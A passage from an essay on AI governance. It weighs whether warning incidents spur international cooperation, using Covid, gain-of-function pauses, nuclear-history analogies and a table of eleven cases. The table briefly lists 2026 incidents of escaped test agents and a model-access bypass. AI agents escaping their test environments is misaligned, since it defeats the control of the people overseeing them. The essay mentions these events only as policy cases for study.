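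Soares considered two replies. He found it hard to understand the first, that AI might need only modest help from governments. He had some sympathy for the second, that advisers who understood the danger would be more senior by the next crisis, but he doubted that good advisers make much difference. Readers objected that Covid is only one example, and that governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and before the year-2000 computer bug. One reader defended him, saying AI is a harder problem than any of those, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

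Covid is also a poor test because nobody has established that a laboratory caused it, so Soares was asking governments to ban something that might have had no part in the disaster. A better comparison is the United States' 2014 pause in funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which followed safety lapses at federal laboratories in which nobody died. The government lifted the pause three years later, once it had an oversight framework, as Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* (2021) recounts. These lapses, which clearly came from laboratories, led to a restriction faster than a pandemic of uncertain origin did.

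Soares may also have judged the response too early. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes Trump preparing to crack down on virology, and in May 2025 he suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. The suspension came five years after the pandemic began and bound only the United States.

The American turn towards testing in 2026 contradicts part of Soares's argument. An administration that had dismissed much of the earlier concern about AI safety ordered a testing process within two months of the Mythos disclosure. The order dealt with hacking ability, the danger Mythos had made vivid, and Chesterman also attributes the change to worries about cybersecurity. Mythos very probably caused that part of the policy, even though no disaster had occurred. It may have helped that officials were directly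 affected, since the model had found weaknesses in their own classified networks.

But voluntary testing by classified methods fell well short of what the optimists hope for, and nothing in the order slowed development of stronger models. Soares's prediction was mainly about whether governments would coordinate on restraint, and by that standard it still held in December.

Neither side of this debate paid much attention to what happened in 2026, when a warning led one government to do more but made it less willing to share. Another reader of Soares's post suggested that a warning shot might change companies even if policy stayed the same. Anthropic rewrote its conditions for outside cyber tests within weeks of the summer's incidents, though no law required it to.

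### What comparisons with nuclear history can support

Many of these arguments rely on comparisons with nuclear weapons and reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the technology's early years, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics say AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is software, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree on its risks as they did after Hiroshima.

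Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable. If American officials could seriously propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, people can discuss something similar for AI without seeming naive.

Historical cases have reasonable uses, but none of them shows what a future AI incident would cause. The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows that governments can consider a radical idea and still reject it. Using it as a warning requires knowing why it failed. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Another also blames secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. The lessons for designing an AI treaty depend on which account is right, and there is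 only this one case to learn from.

According to the works Hatz reviewed, researchers cannot directly observe what would otherwise have happened, a single case proves little, and the surviving records may be biased. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 works in the review cannot show how often researchers looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend.

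Comparisons within nuclear history are stronger evidence than inferences from reactors to AI. Ding (2024) compared several American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. This supports the idea that rivals will find it easier to exchange warnings than to examine each other's AI models.

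### Eleven cases side by side

Five conditions recur in explanations of why governments cooperate or close themselves off. The table shows whether each event did harm abroad, whether somebody had a detailed proposal before the event or within about three months after it, and whether officials treated the event as a leak of dangerous technology. It also shows whether one state controlled the supply and whether an international body already had authority in the field. Several of these entries are judgement calls.

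| Event | Harm abroad | Draft ready | Read as a leak | One state controls supply | Competent body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic spies, 1946 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Britain shut out for 12 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Hotline and partial test ban within a year |
| India's nuclear test, 1974 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Closed group of suppliers |
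| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Binding notification in five months; inspections still voluntary |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Worldwide hull rule in three years; separate liability rules |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Binding duty to report in about two years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight | Yes | No | No | Yes | Voluntary plan, later a declaration |
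| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Joint inquiry; separate approvals |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Parallel national enforcement |
| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Foreigners cut off for 18 days; Mythos 5 stayed restricted |
| Escaped test agents, summer 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | New rules from a developer; national inquiries |

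Of the conditions compared, having a draft ready is the most clearly associated with binding rules. All four events that led to binding international rules within about three years had a draft ready, and none of the four events without one led to such rules in that time. But three of the four events without a draft happened in 2026, so governments have had only months to respond. Hindsight also makes this condition look stronger, because historians look for the early drafts of treaties that succeeded and rarely search the archives for drafts that led nowhere.

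All three events that officials clearly read as leaks led to restrictions on who could have the technology. When one state controlled the supply, it shut out even its allies, and when several states did, they formed a group. This pattern is partly circular because the restrictions are part of the evidence that officials read the events as leaks. The limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that a government can impose similar restrictions without an incident.

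Harm abroad predicts binding rules much less well than theories of focusing events suggest. Two of the five events that clearly did harm abroad led to binding rules, and so did two of the other six. A competent body seems to help more, but the missile crisis is an exception, because the superpowers could check compliance with the test ban themselves.

Fukushima and the Exxon Valdez have almost the same codes on the five conditions but very different outcomes, so the conditions must leave out something important. The United States wanted double hulls but opposed the rules proposed after Fukushima. Adding the interests of the most powerful state as a condition would explain both cases, but it would also make the scheme easier to fit to any result. The five yes-or-no conditions already allow 32 combinations, and at least 21 of them have no case here.

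The table provides the least evidence about testing. None of the binding agreements gave foreign officials a right to examine a product before its owner used or sold it. The 737 MAX inquiry came closest, but it reviewed an approval the American regulator had already given.
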